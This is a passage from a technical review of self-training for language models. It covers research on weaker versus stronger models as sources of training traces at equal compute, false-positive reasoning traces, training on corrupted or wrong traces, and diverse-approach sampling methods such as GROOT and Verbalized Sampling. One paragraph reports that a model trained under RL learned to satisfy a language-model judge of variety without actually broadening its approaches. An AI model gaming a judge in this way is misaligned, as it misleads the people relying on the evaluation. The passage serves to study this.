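A developer can also get a wider sample by using a smaller model. Each trace takes less compute, so the same budget allows more attempts at each problem, but a larger share of the accepted traces is likely to be false positives. In 2024, when developers usually took training traces from the strongest model their budget allowed, Bansal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the benefit of more traces outweighed the harm from more false positives.

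### How many more attempts

A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations to produce one token. If it makes S attempts at each of n problems, and its traces average W tokens, sampling takes n · S · W · 2P operations. Suppose a small model (P₁, S₁) and a large one (P₂, S₂) get the same total budget and write traces of the same length. Everything else cancels, leaving

S₁ = (P₂ / P₁) · S₂

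Gemma2-27B has three times as many parameters as Gemma2-9B, so the smaller model can make three attempts for each one by the larger model with the same compute. Bansal and colleagues compared three attempts with one at the low budget and 30 with 10 at the high budget. The table shows how far the smaller model's accepted traces exceeded the larger model's.

| | MATH, low | MATH, high | GSM8K, low | GSM8K, high |
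|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11% | +6% | +8% | +1% |
| Solution diversity | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |

The researchers also rated the reasoning in 50 solutions from each model. The smaller model's false-positive share was 7% higher on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. If these are percentage points, the gap on MATH is three or four solutions, which could easily be due to chance. But the pattern was similar when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 500 solutions, so the gap is probably real.

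Even with this gap, the smaller model supplied many more sound traces. At the low budget on MATH, it produces 186 distinct accepted traces for every 100 from the larger model. If 27% of the smaller model's accepted traces and 20% of the larger model's are flawed, the smaller model supplies 136 sound traces and 50 flawed ones, compared with 80 and 20 from the larger model.

### Accuracy after training

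Bansal and colleagues trained three models to imitate the accepted traces. The table gives the relative gain in accuracy, in percent, from using Gemma2-9B's traces instead of Gemma2-27B's.

| Model trained | MATH, low | MATH, high | GSM8K, low | GSM8K, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

These gains are modest, since a relative gain of 6% would raise accuracy from 30% to 31.8%. But the smaller model's traces did at least as well as the larger model's in all 12 comparisons. Training Gemma2-9B on its own traces, which is one round of self-training, matched or beat training it on the larger model's. Gemma2-27B improved more when trained on the smaller model's traces than on its own.

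The advantage came from the extra attempts. When each model made only one attempt per problem, the larger model's traces gave better results.

The researchers also compared Gemini 1.5 Flash with the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google hadn't published the models' sizes, so the comparison matched them on price, which is only a rough guide to compute. This gave Flash 35 attempts for each one by Pro. Flash covered 81% of the MATH problems and Pro 61.1%. Training on Flash's traces gave relative gains of 10.9% to 31.6% over training on Pro's, and even five attempts by Flash, at a seventh of the price, gave gains of 5.7% to 19.1%. In programming, the weaker model's data helped in some settings but not others.

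### Coverage or more solutions per problem?

To separate coverage from solution diversity, Bansal and colleagues trained on three versions of Gemma2-9B's MATH traces:

- Low coverage, low solution diversity: one attempt per problem, kept if the answer is right.
- High coverage, low solution diversity: 30 attempts per problem, keeping one accepted trace.
- High coverage, high solution diversity: 30 attempts per problem, keeping about 11 distinct accepted traces on average.

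All three models did better with high coverage than with low coverage, and best when solution diversity was also high. The paper reports coverage of 27% after one attempt and 43% after 30, but elsewhere it gives 70.7% for 30 attempts. The 43% is probably the figure for three attempts. If so, the ablation raised coverage from 27% to 70.7%, not to 43%.

The gain from coverage matters most for the dispute over hard problems. Keeping one trace from 30 attempts improved accuracy even though it added problems that the model rarely solves, which should raise the false-positive share. The gain from solution diversity is harder to interpret because keeping every accepted trace gives easy problems more weight. That should lower the false-positive share again, so fewer false positives could account for part of the gain.

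### Do students inherit the flaws?

A model trained on flawed traces could get more answers right while reasoning worse. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the trained models' solutions to MATH problems three times and averaged the results. The share of false positives, meaning solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, was about the same whether a model had trained on the weaker or the stronger model's traces. But model judges of that period missed many flaws, so this check could have missed a small difference.

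Accuracy on Functional MATH, which changes the numbers in MATH problems, is a check that doesn't need a judge. A method that works only by luck, such as adding 2 tickets to 2 dollars, should fail when the numbers change. Gemma-7B still improved by about 6% in relative terms with the weaker model's traces, and Gemma2-9B improved by 2.5% to 4.5%. Gemma2-27B did about equally well with either set.

A model can also write flawed traces without having learned from any. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained a small model on computer-generated word problems whose steps a program can check exactly. Every training trace was valid, and none needed more than 15 operations. They then tested the model on longer problems:

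| Operations needed | Accuracy | False-positive share | Slip-through probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 27% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 30% |

The last column is calculated from their counts, assuming that every wrong answer came with an invalid trace. The slip-through probability barely changes, while the false-positive share rises about sixtyfold. Rao and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern, and the result here doesn't depend on human or model judges. The slip-through probability is high partly because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

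Clean training data therefore doesn't prevent false positives on problems harder than those in training. The same may be true of the Gemma models. If most of their flawed solutions occur because the test problems are difficult, a small effect of the training data would be hard to detect.

### Without an answer check

The weaker Gemma model lost its advantage when Bansal and colleagues trained on MATH solutions without using the known answers. More than 65% of both models' solutions then had wrong answers. Filtering the solutions with a language model reduced this share to about 25%. With or without this filter, the larger model's data gave slightly better results.

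Between 40% and 48% of the Gemini models' unfiltered solutions were wrong, but Flash's data still gave better results than Pro's. However, when Bansal and colleagues trained Gemma-7B and Gemma2-9B on Flash's unfiltered solutions, five attempts per problem worked better than 35. They suggest that 35 attempts did worse because they contain more wrong solutions. This explanation is incomplete, because without a filter the expected share of wrong solutions is the same for five attempts as for 35.

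Extra attempts also help less without an answer check, because every problem enters the training data after the first attempt, whether or not its solution is right. When answers are checked, extra attempts add problems the model had previously failed.

### Other studies of weak teachers

Other studies support parts of this result, but they don't repeat the comparison at equal sampling compute. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on right-answer traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model scored 59.0% on MATH-500. Training on its traces raised the larger model's score from 60.2% to 79.0%, close to the 80.2% it reached with GRPO.

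Without the answer check, the larger model scored 71.2%, so filtering added nearly eight points. It added only 0.2 points when a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a 14-billion-parameter one. The 1.5B teacher had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and it was a better teacher than a 32B model that hadn't. The 1.5B model was weak in size and accuracy, but it had been trained in a kind of reasoning that the student had not. Each teacher generated only one trace per problem, so the study doesn't test the benefit of more attempts.

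In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found another possible advantage of weaker models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on traces from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then had it write its own traces for the same problems. The original pretrained model learned more from these than from the stronger models' traces, even with one trace per problem. The researchers think this is because traces like a model's own are easier for it to fit and require less memorization. This could help explain why Gemma2-9B did well with its own traces, but not why Gemma2-27B learned less from its own traces than from the smaller model's.

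A stronger teacher doesn't always make better use of compute in other kinds of training either. In on-policy distillation, a student generates its own traces and learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to each token. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) reports that, at equal compute, a 32B teacher was no more efficient than a teacher of the student's own size, and that GRPO beat both. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends a weaker teacher for small compute budgets and a stronger one for large ones, but it attributes the weaker teacher's advantage to the smaller gap in ability between teacher and student, not to extra samples. Neither study filters traces by their answers, so neither shows how much harm false positives do.

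### Training on wrong or irrelevant traces

The Gemma results raise the question of whether a trace has to be correct to be useful. Several researchers have tested this by corrupting the traces while keeping the right answers.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each normal training example contained a maze, a trace recording how a search algorithm explored it, and the path from start to goal. In the swapped version, the trace came from a different maze. Puduppully and colleagues also swapped traces between their word problems.

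In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used questions about short texts. A correct trace named the question type and the relevant facts, while a wrong trace misidentified both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Correct traces | Wrong or swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 79.9 | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| Word problems, up to 15 operations | 100.0 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
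| Word problems, exactly 15 operations | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| Questions about overlapping events, Qwen3 1.7B | 52.9 | 63.9 | 60.3 |
| Questions from web searches, Qwen3 1.7B | 26.3 | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| Simple reading questions, Llama 3.2 1B | 94.4 | 86.2 | 96.5 |

The most surprising result comes from mazes, where training on irrelevant search records worked slightly better than training on correct ones, and far better than training on paths alone. On another type of maze, training on irrelevant records gave 89.1% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for correct ones.

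On the word problems, by contrast, swapped traces were worse than no traces. On problems with 20 or more operations, the model scored about the same with them as it would have by always answering 0. The difference may arise because a maze path already consists of many small steps, so the model can do some of the work while writing its answer. But a word problem's answer is a single number, so any intermediate results have to appear in the trace.

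But even for word problems, a trace can be useful without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces with the words and numbers scrambled in roughly the first tenth of the sentences. The model never wrote a valid trace, but it scored 60.1% on problems with 23 operations, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces. Scrambling more of each trace lowered accuracy, especially on longer problems.

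The reading questions are a weaker test because correct traces often didn't help. In four of the six pairings of model and dataset, training without traces beat training with correct ones. But the students did learn the flaws. On the questions about overlapping events, Qwen named the right type of question 47.1% of the time after training on correct traces and 20.4% after training on wrong ones, though its accuracy still rose. This differs from Bansal and colleagues' finding, perhaps because every training trace here was flawed in the same two ways.

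In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue from such results that people shouldn't treat traces as a record of a model's thinking. Kambhampati also co-wrote all three experimental papers. These mostly used small models and artificial tasks, so the results may not carry over to larger models that train on their own mathematical reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning repair the damage?

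In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested whether a model can recover from training on bad traces. They added six kinds of realistic error to GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each error through the rest of the calculation. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of clean and corrupted solutions.

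The chance of a right answer in two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. This average includes solutions with wrong final answers. Correct traces with a wrong answer attached did the most harm, and wrong traces with the right answer attached did the least.

GRPO then raised accuracy to about 60% whether the earlier data was clean or corrupted. Accuracy after GRPO was 69.3% when the model started with eight short examples of false arithmetic, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and 35.0% when it started with no examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that imitation mainly teaches the format of a trace, and that reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning.

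But false positives should be harder to unlearn than these errors. Reinforcement learning discourages a mistake like adding 655 and 115 to get 26, because it usually leads to a wrong final answer, but it rewards a bad method that reaches the right one. Misra and colleagues checked only final answers, so the reasoning may not have recovered as fully as the accuracy.

Valmeekam and colleagues checked the traces as well as the answers. During GRPO, the accuracy of one model trained on correct search records rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

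### Spurious steps in successful traces

Setlur and colleagues found that bad steps can do harm even when a trace ends in the right answer. They kept the number of problems fixed at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of accepted traces from 10,000 to 50,000. Accuracy eventually stopped improving, and on GSM8K it got worse.

One suspected problem is "causal confusion", in which a model learns to treat an irrelevant step as the reason for the next one. Suppose a trace calculates the cost of 3 tickets at 5 dollars each by writing 3 + 5 = 8, and then 3 × 5 = 15. Training on this trace makes the multiplication more likely after the useless addition. On another problem, the model may write the addition but fail to recover from it.

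To test this, the researchers collected steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer and inserted them into traces that still ended correctly. A model trained on the altered traces did worse than the model that wrote the originals, and often produced more of these bad steps. This is direct evidence that flaws in traces with correct answers can lower accuracy. However, the researchers chose steps that were especially likely to do harm, so ordinary false positives may be less harmful.

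Even a trace without errors may be poor training data. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) reports that some traces continue long after supporting the answer, and that cutting off this extra text improved training. Setlur and colleagues' additional traces may have contained unhelpful text as well as mistakes.

### Why flawed traces may do little harm

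These experiments suggest two accounts of how traces help. According to the first, traces help mainly by giving the model a consistent format and more room to compute. If so, flawed traces should reduce accuracy only slightly, and removing them should help little. The maze experiments and the recovery under GRPO fit this account.

The second account is that models learn the individual steps. If so, flaws should do more harm as they become more common, especially on problems where the bad method no longer works. The collapse on longer word problems and the experiment with inserted steps both fit this account. So does FAPO's trial run, where penalizing correct answers reached through flawed reasoning raised final accuracy.

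The type of error may explain much of the disagreement. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) trained a small model on program-generated arithmetic traces. The model still learned addition perfectly when they randomly changed 70% of the digits in every finished trace. Errors that carried through the rest of the calculation did much more damage, even at lower rates. Random errors differ from trace to trace and can average out, while errors that affect later steps leave the model with fewer reliable steps to learn from.

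False positives often contain only local slips or mistakes that cancel out. These should do less harm than bad methods that repeatedly reach the right answer. This could explain why Gemma2-9B's extra flawed traces had so little effect.

The consistency of the traces also matters. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the search records, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Havrilla and Iyer found a similar pattern when they deleted lines from every addition trace. Deleting three quarters of the lines reduced accuracy to 60%, while deleting all of them gave 91%. A self-training loop normally produces a mixture of sound and flawed traces, so the success of a model trained entirely on irrelevant traces doesn't show that such a mixture is safe.

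Bansal and colleagues compared two sets of traces that both contained flaws, so they couldn't measure how much the flaws lowered accuracy. A more direct test would replace the flawed traces in Gemma2-9B's data with sound ones for the same problems, keeping the number of traces and their format the same. Accuracy should barely change if format is what matters, but should rise if models learn the steps, most of all on problems harder than those in training.

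## Training on different approaches, including wrong ones

A developer can also diversify a sample by having the model try different approaches to the same problems. In September 2026, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata at the University of Edinburgh tested this in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*. A model learned more from varied solutions, even wrong ones, than from correct solutions produced by ordinary sampling, which is strong evidence for putting diversity first.

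Ordinary sampling gives the model the same prompt several times. The attempts are independent, so most of them follow the approach the model favours. If that approach doesn't work on a problem, further attempts mostly repeat the failure.

### Two ways to list approaches

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced one remedy in *Verbalized Sampling*. For example, they ask a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of just one joke. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

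They blame the usual lack of variety partly on human raters, who prefer familiar text. Suppose training rewards typical text with weight w and penalizes drift from the pretrained model with weight β. Among equally good responses, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

p(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + w/β

and p is the pretrained model's probability. If γ is 3, two responses that started at 60% and 40% end at 77% and 23%. Asking for a list helps, on this account, because the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for several is a varied list.

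Asking a model to state a probability for each answer, as the Verbalized Sampling prompt does, may add little to the range of answers it gives. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), models gave up to 1,000 answers to simple questions. Llama 8B covered 95.2% of the range of valid answers with a plain request for a list and 95.0% with the Verbalized Sampling prompt. GPT-4o covered 91.2% and 92.0%, respectively.

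Gurung and colleagues apply Verbalized Sampling to approaches rather than finished answers, and compare it with their own method, GROOT. For programming problems, both work as follows.

1. The model plans. With Verbalized Sampling, it lists four approaches and their probabilities. With GROOT, it writes a decision tree, in which each branch is a choice such as which algorithm to use, and picks four different paths through the tree.
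2. Each approach goes into a separate prompt as a hidden instruction. The model writes its reasoning and a program as if it had thought of the approach itself.
3. The researchers discard traces that mention the instruction, and run the programs on a set of tests.
4. The model trains on the original problem followed by the trace, without the instruction.

Unlike the hints in STaR's rationalization, the instruction contains only the model's own plan, so the model can't pass the tests by copying the answer from it.

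### An example about trains

In one training problem, up to 500 cities lie along a line, and up to 200,000 trains each run between two of them. The program has to answer up to 100,000 queries about how many trains run entirely within a given stretch. Checking every train for every query could take 20 billion steps, which is too slow. One of the eight ordinary attempts did this, and none of the eight passed the tests.

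With Verbalized Sampling, one of four programs passed. The passing program builds a table of running totals, then answers each query with one subtraction. It takes the number of trains that end by the last city of the stretch and subtracts the number of those that start before its first city. The model had given the plan for this program a probability of 10%, while the program from the plan it rated highest, at 95%, failed. The four probabilities add up to 140%, so they are not a real distribution.

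With GROOT, three of four programs passed. But one of the three was written from a plan that describes checking every train directly and then gives reasons this would be too slow. The program sorts the trains and keeps running counts instead. Another passing program's plan outlines a binary search and then describes it as invalid. The successful Verbalized Sampling program also departs from its plan, which describes a different method of sweeping along the line.

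Four different plans therefore don't guarantee four different approaches in the training data. In this example, the most useful part of a plan may have been the warning that the obvious method is too slow.

### Results with four attempts per problem

Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on hard problems, which they defined as those it solved at most twice in 64 ordinary attempts. The training set, Cobalt, contained 1,833 of these. With four attempts at each, GROOT solved 155 problems and ordinary sampling solved 42. GROOT produced 220 accepted traces (about 3.0% of its attempts), Verbalized Sampling produced 194, and ordinary sampling produced 44 (about 0.6%).

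The researchers estimate that ordinary sampling, even at a higher temperature, would need about 26 attempts per problem to match GROOT. This assumes that the number of solved problems grows linearly with the number of attempts, but growth slows as the easier problems run out. Ordinary sampling at that temperature solved 60 problems in four attempts and 379 in 64, which implies that it would need at most about 22 attempts, still more than five times as many as GROOT.

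They then tested the trained models on hard problems from two other programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Attempts per training problem | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary, higher temperature | 64 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
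| GROOT | 4 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |

Ordinary sampling worked best with eight attempts per problem at the higher temperature, and the model trained on those samples reached 9.2% at pass@64. GROOT and Verbalized Sampling use about a quarter more compute because of the extra planning call. The added compute doesn't explain their lead, since doubling ordinary sampling to eight attempts at the standard temperature gave only 5.3%.

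The gain also appears on the complete benchmarks, where pass@64 rose from 34.3% to 40.9% with GROOT and 42.0% with Verbalized Sampling. This check is useful because selecting test problems that ordinary sampling usually fails could favour any method whose strengths differ from those of ordinary sampling.

On the hard problems, even the best model fails more than 98% of single attempts, so the wider coverage is most useful when tests can pick out the rare success. Without tests, a model can try to combine its solutions. Each model wrote 16 solutions and merged them in groups of four, over ten rounds. On Cobalt's hard test problems, this raised pass@1 from 4.2% to 10.6% for the Verbalized Sampling model and from 0.9% to 3.8% for the model trained on four ordinary attempts.

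### Temperature and variety of approach

Raising the temperature is a less precise way to get new approaches because it affects every word. Suppose a model chooses its usual approach 98% of the time and another 2% of the time, and the rest of the trace has 20 places where it makes a mistake 1% of the time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of the other approach to 7%. But the chance of a mistake at each place rises to 4.5%, so the chance of avoiding them all falls from 82% to 40%. The chance of taking the other approach without a mistake therefore rises only from 1.6% to 2.8%. Excluding the least likely words, as Gurung and colleagues did, limits the extra mistakes.

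In their experiments, four ordinary attempts solved 42 problems at a temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5 and 34 at 2.5. GROOT and Verbalized Sampling let a developer set separate temperatures for planning and for writing the solution. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of problems solved from 146 to 169 with GROOT and from 143 to 162 with Verbalized Sampling. Raising the temperature for writing solutions helped only up to 1.0, and at 2.0 both methods solved 141. The variety from a high temperature seems to help the model choose an approach but interfere with carrying it out.

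Common measures of diversity can confuse new wording with new approaches. For *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, 17 people judged whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. The researchers then reworded solutions that shared an approach, and these scored as more different on two common measures than solutions with different approaches did. A developer who raises the sampling temperature until such a score improves may therefore get new wording but few new approaches.

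Rewarding a model for varied approaches can make its approaches less varied. The same researchers tried this in reinforcement learning, using a language model to judge variety. A separate judge then found an average of 1.4 to 1.5 approaches in 16 correct solutions, compared with 1.8 after ordinary GRPO and 2.3 before training. The model had learned to satisfy the first judge without broadening its methods.

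### Why wider sampling need not mean harder problems

Sampling harder problems usually lowers the chance that an attempt is sound, but trying a new approach to the same problem can raise it. Suppose a model's usual approach to a problem never works, while another approach, which it tries 2% of the time, works half the time. Then only 1% of ordinary attempts are sound. If 1% of unsound attempts slip through, about half the accepted traces are false positives.

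Now suppose the model lists four approaches, including the one that works, and tries each once. On average, the four attempts produce 0.5 sound traces and 0.035 flawed ones that pass the check, so the false-positive share is about 7%. The problem and the check are the same as before, but the model finds a sound solution far more often.

The rise in Cobalt's pass rate from 0.6% to 3.0% fits this explanation. But Gurung and colleagues scored programs by running tests and didn't grade the reasoning, so the share of passing programs with flawed reasoning is unknown. New approaches could also produce flawed traces that are more likely to pass.

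The benefit depends on whether the model can carry out at least one of the new approaches. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, repeated sampling gave better results when the set of solutions covered more approaches, with set size and expected accuracy per solution held constant. But fine-tuning a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems it could solve by following the alternatives. On other problems, listing more approaches adds only failures and false positives.

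### Training only on failures

To separate variety from correctness, Gurung and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B only on programs that failed the tests. Pass@64 on the held-out hard problems was:

| Source of the traces | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 attempts | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| GROOT | 15.5 | 12.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 17.5 | 14.8 |

GROOT's failures taught the model much more than ordinary failures did. Correct answers can't explain that gap, because neither set contained any.

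The gap between correct and incorrect traces is harder to judge. Four attempts at 1,833 problems give about 7,100 GROOT failures but only 220 successes, and the researchers don't appear to have made the two sets the same size. If they didn't, 220 correct traces were more useful than thousands of incorrect ones.

They did equalize them in a second task, in which the model plans roughly the next 200 words of a novel. A plan's score is the percentage by which it reduces perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the real passage. The table shows the percentage of passages for which at least one of eight plans scored 10% or more. For the untrained model, this was 6.0%.

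| Source of the plans | Trained on high-scoring plans | Random plans | Worst plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| GROOT | 10.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 10.8 | 9.9 | 8.6 |

Training on the worst GROOT plans produced only a fifth of the gain from training on the best ones. For Verbalized Sampling plans, the fraction was about half. In programming, training on failed programs produced about three quarters of the gain from training on successful ones. The two tasks aren't directly comparable because the worst plans are a more extreme selection than failed programs, but quality may matter more than the programming results suggest.

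### Variety or a habit of planning?

Failed traces could also help by teaching a model how to work through a problem, whether or not the traces are varied. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 ordinary traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They then trained several other models on either the 22,222 traces with right answers or the 25,778 with wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, models trained on the traces with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the traces with right answers.

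The models did not simply memorize the wrong answers. On the training problems, the pretrained Qwen3 4B model scored about 13% before training, 36.4% after training on right answers and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that models mainly learn behaviours such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long argument. Problem diversity also made little difference: 128 attempts at each of 500 problems gave about the same accuracy as four attempts at each of 16,000.

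Two other studies found wrong answers useful for training. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on wrong-answer traces from a stronger model can work better than training on correct solutions written by people, and notes that many of the wrong-answer traces contain valid steps. *Hint Tuning* attributes the usefulness of its unfiltered traces to their variety, citing lengths that varied about four times as much as those of the correct traces alone.

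The Edinburgh results could partly reflect a habit of planning. The hidden instruction makes the model explain a plan before it writes a program, and after training the model may do this without the instruction. Training on ordinary failures would then add little, because they show only what the model already does. It could still help the pretrained models that Yu and colleagues used, which had not yet learned to reason at length.

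A developer could test this by giving the model one plan per problem and having it make four attempts with that plan. If training on those traces worked nearly as well, planning would matter more than variety. Gurung and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

Failed programs also have different faults from false positives. A failed program may use the right approach but contain one bug, or be correct but too slow. The corrupted-trace experiments in the previous section suggest that the type of error matters. The type should matter more over several rounds, since each round's tests would reject failing programs but keep accepting false positives. The Edinburgh researchers collected traces and trained on them only once, so their results don't show that a self-training loop can safely ignore false positives.

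### A larger teacher and longer answers

Gurung and colleagues also had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, write the training traces. Models trained on its traces often ran out of room at the usual limit of about 8,000 tokens, so the researchers doubled the limit for this comparison. Pass@64 on the held-out hard problems was:

| Model that wrote the traces | Ordinary | GROOT | Verbalized Sampling |
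|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B itself | 5.8 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 13.4 | 17.8 | 17.7 |

The small model learned more from its own varied traces than from the large model's ordinary ones. This advantage almost disappeared on Cobalt's test problems, which resemble the training problems. On those, the small model scored 39.3% when trained on the large model's ordinary traces, 39.5% when trained on its own GROOT traces, and 40.3% when trained on its own Verbalized Sampling traces.

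The researchers also say that the small model's incorrect traces beat the large model's ordinary ones. They base this on results at the shorter limit, where the incorrect traces gave 12.8% and 14.8% on the held-out problems and the large model's traces gave 12.4%. On Cobalt, the large model's traces were clearly better, giving 36.5% compared with 26.4% and 29.1% for the incorrect traces.

Answer length complicates all these comparisons. At the shorter limit, 28% of the GROOT model's answers and 33% of the Verbalized Sampling model's were cut off, compared with 3% for the model trained on ordinary samples. This probably explains why these two models' pass@1 on the complete held-out benchmarks was about one percentage point below the untrained model's 21.8%. At the longer limit, they scored 22.1% and 22.6%, and the model trained on ordinary samples scored 21.5%.

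Because its answers are longer, a GROOT model uses more compute for 64 attempts than a model trained on ordinary samples. Some of the gain may come from reasoning for longer. But length can't explain all of the gain, because the models trained on the large model's GROOT and Verbalized Sampling traces hit the length limit even more often and still scored lower.

### Reinforcement learning and a second model

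Gurung and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning and repeated the experiments with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. The table gives pass@64 on the held-out hard problems, which differ because the researchers defined hardness separately for each model.

| Earlier training data | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Nemotron, before RL | Nemotron, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
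| None | 5.2 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Ordinary, 4 attempts | 5.2 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 33.3 |
| GROOT | 15.5 | 18.0 | 19.9 | 31.0 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 17.5 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 33.6 |

With Qwen, both methods kept a clear lead on the held-out problems, but only GROOT's score on them improved. The Verbalized Sampling model got worse on those problems and better on Cobalt, so reinforcement learning may have overfitted it to the training problems. The final Cobalt scores were close, at 39.0% for GROOT, 37.8% for Verbalized Sampling and 36.6% for ordinary sampling.

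With Nemotron, the lead disappeared, and the main remaining benefit was faster improvement during reinforcement learning. The Verbalized Sampling model needed 28 steps to reach the point where it solved 40% of the validation problems within eight attempts. The GROOT model needed 48 steps, and the model trained on ordinary samples needed 64.

Nemotron's earlier lead also depended on the number of attempts used to build the training data. With eight attempts per problem instead of four, pass@64 before reinforcement learning was 15.4% for GROOT, 17.1% for Verbalized Sampling and 14.9% for ordinary sampling. The researchers trained Nemotron only once on each dataset, so chance could account for much of this change. Using a larger teacher raised Nemotron's pass@64 to 25.7% with GROOT and 27.4% with Verbalized Sampling. Before reinforcement learning, this second model therefore also did better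 with varied traces than with ordinary ones, but unlike the first model, it did better with a larger teacher's traces than with its own.
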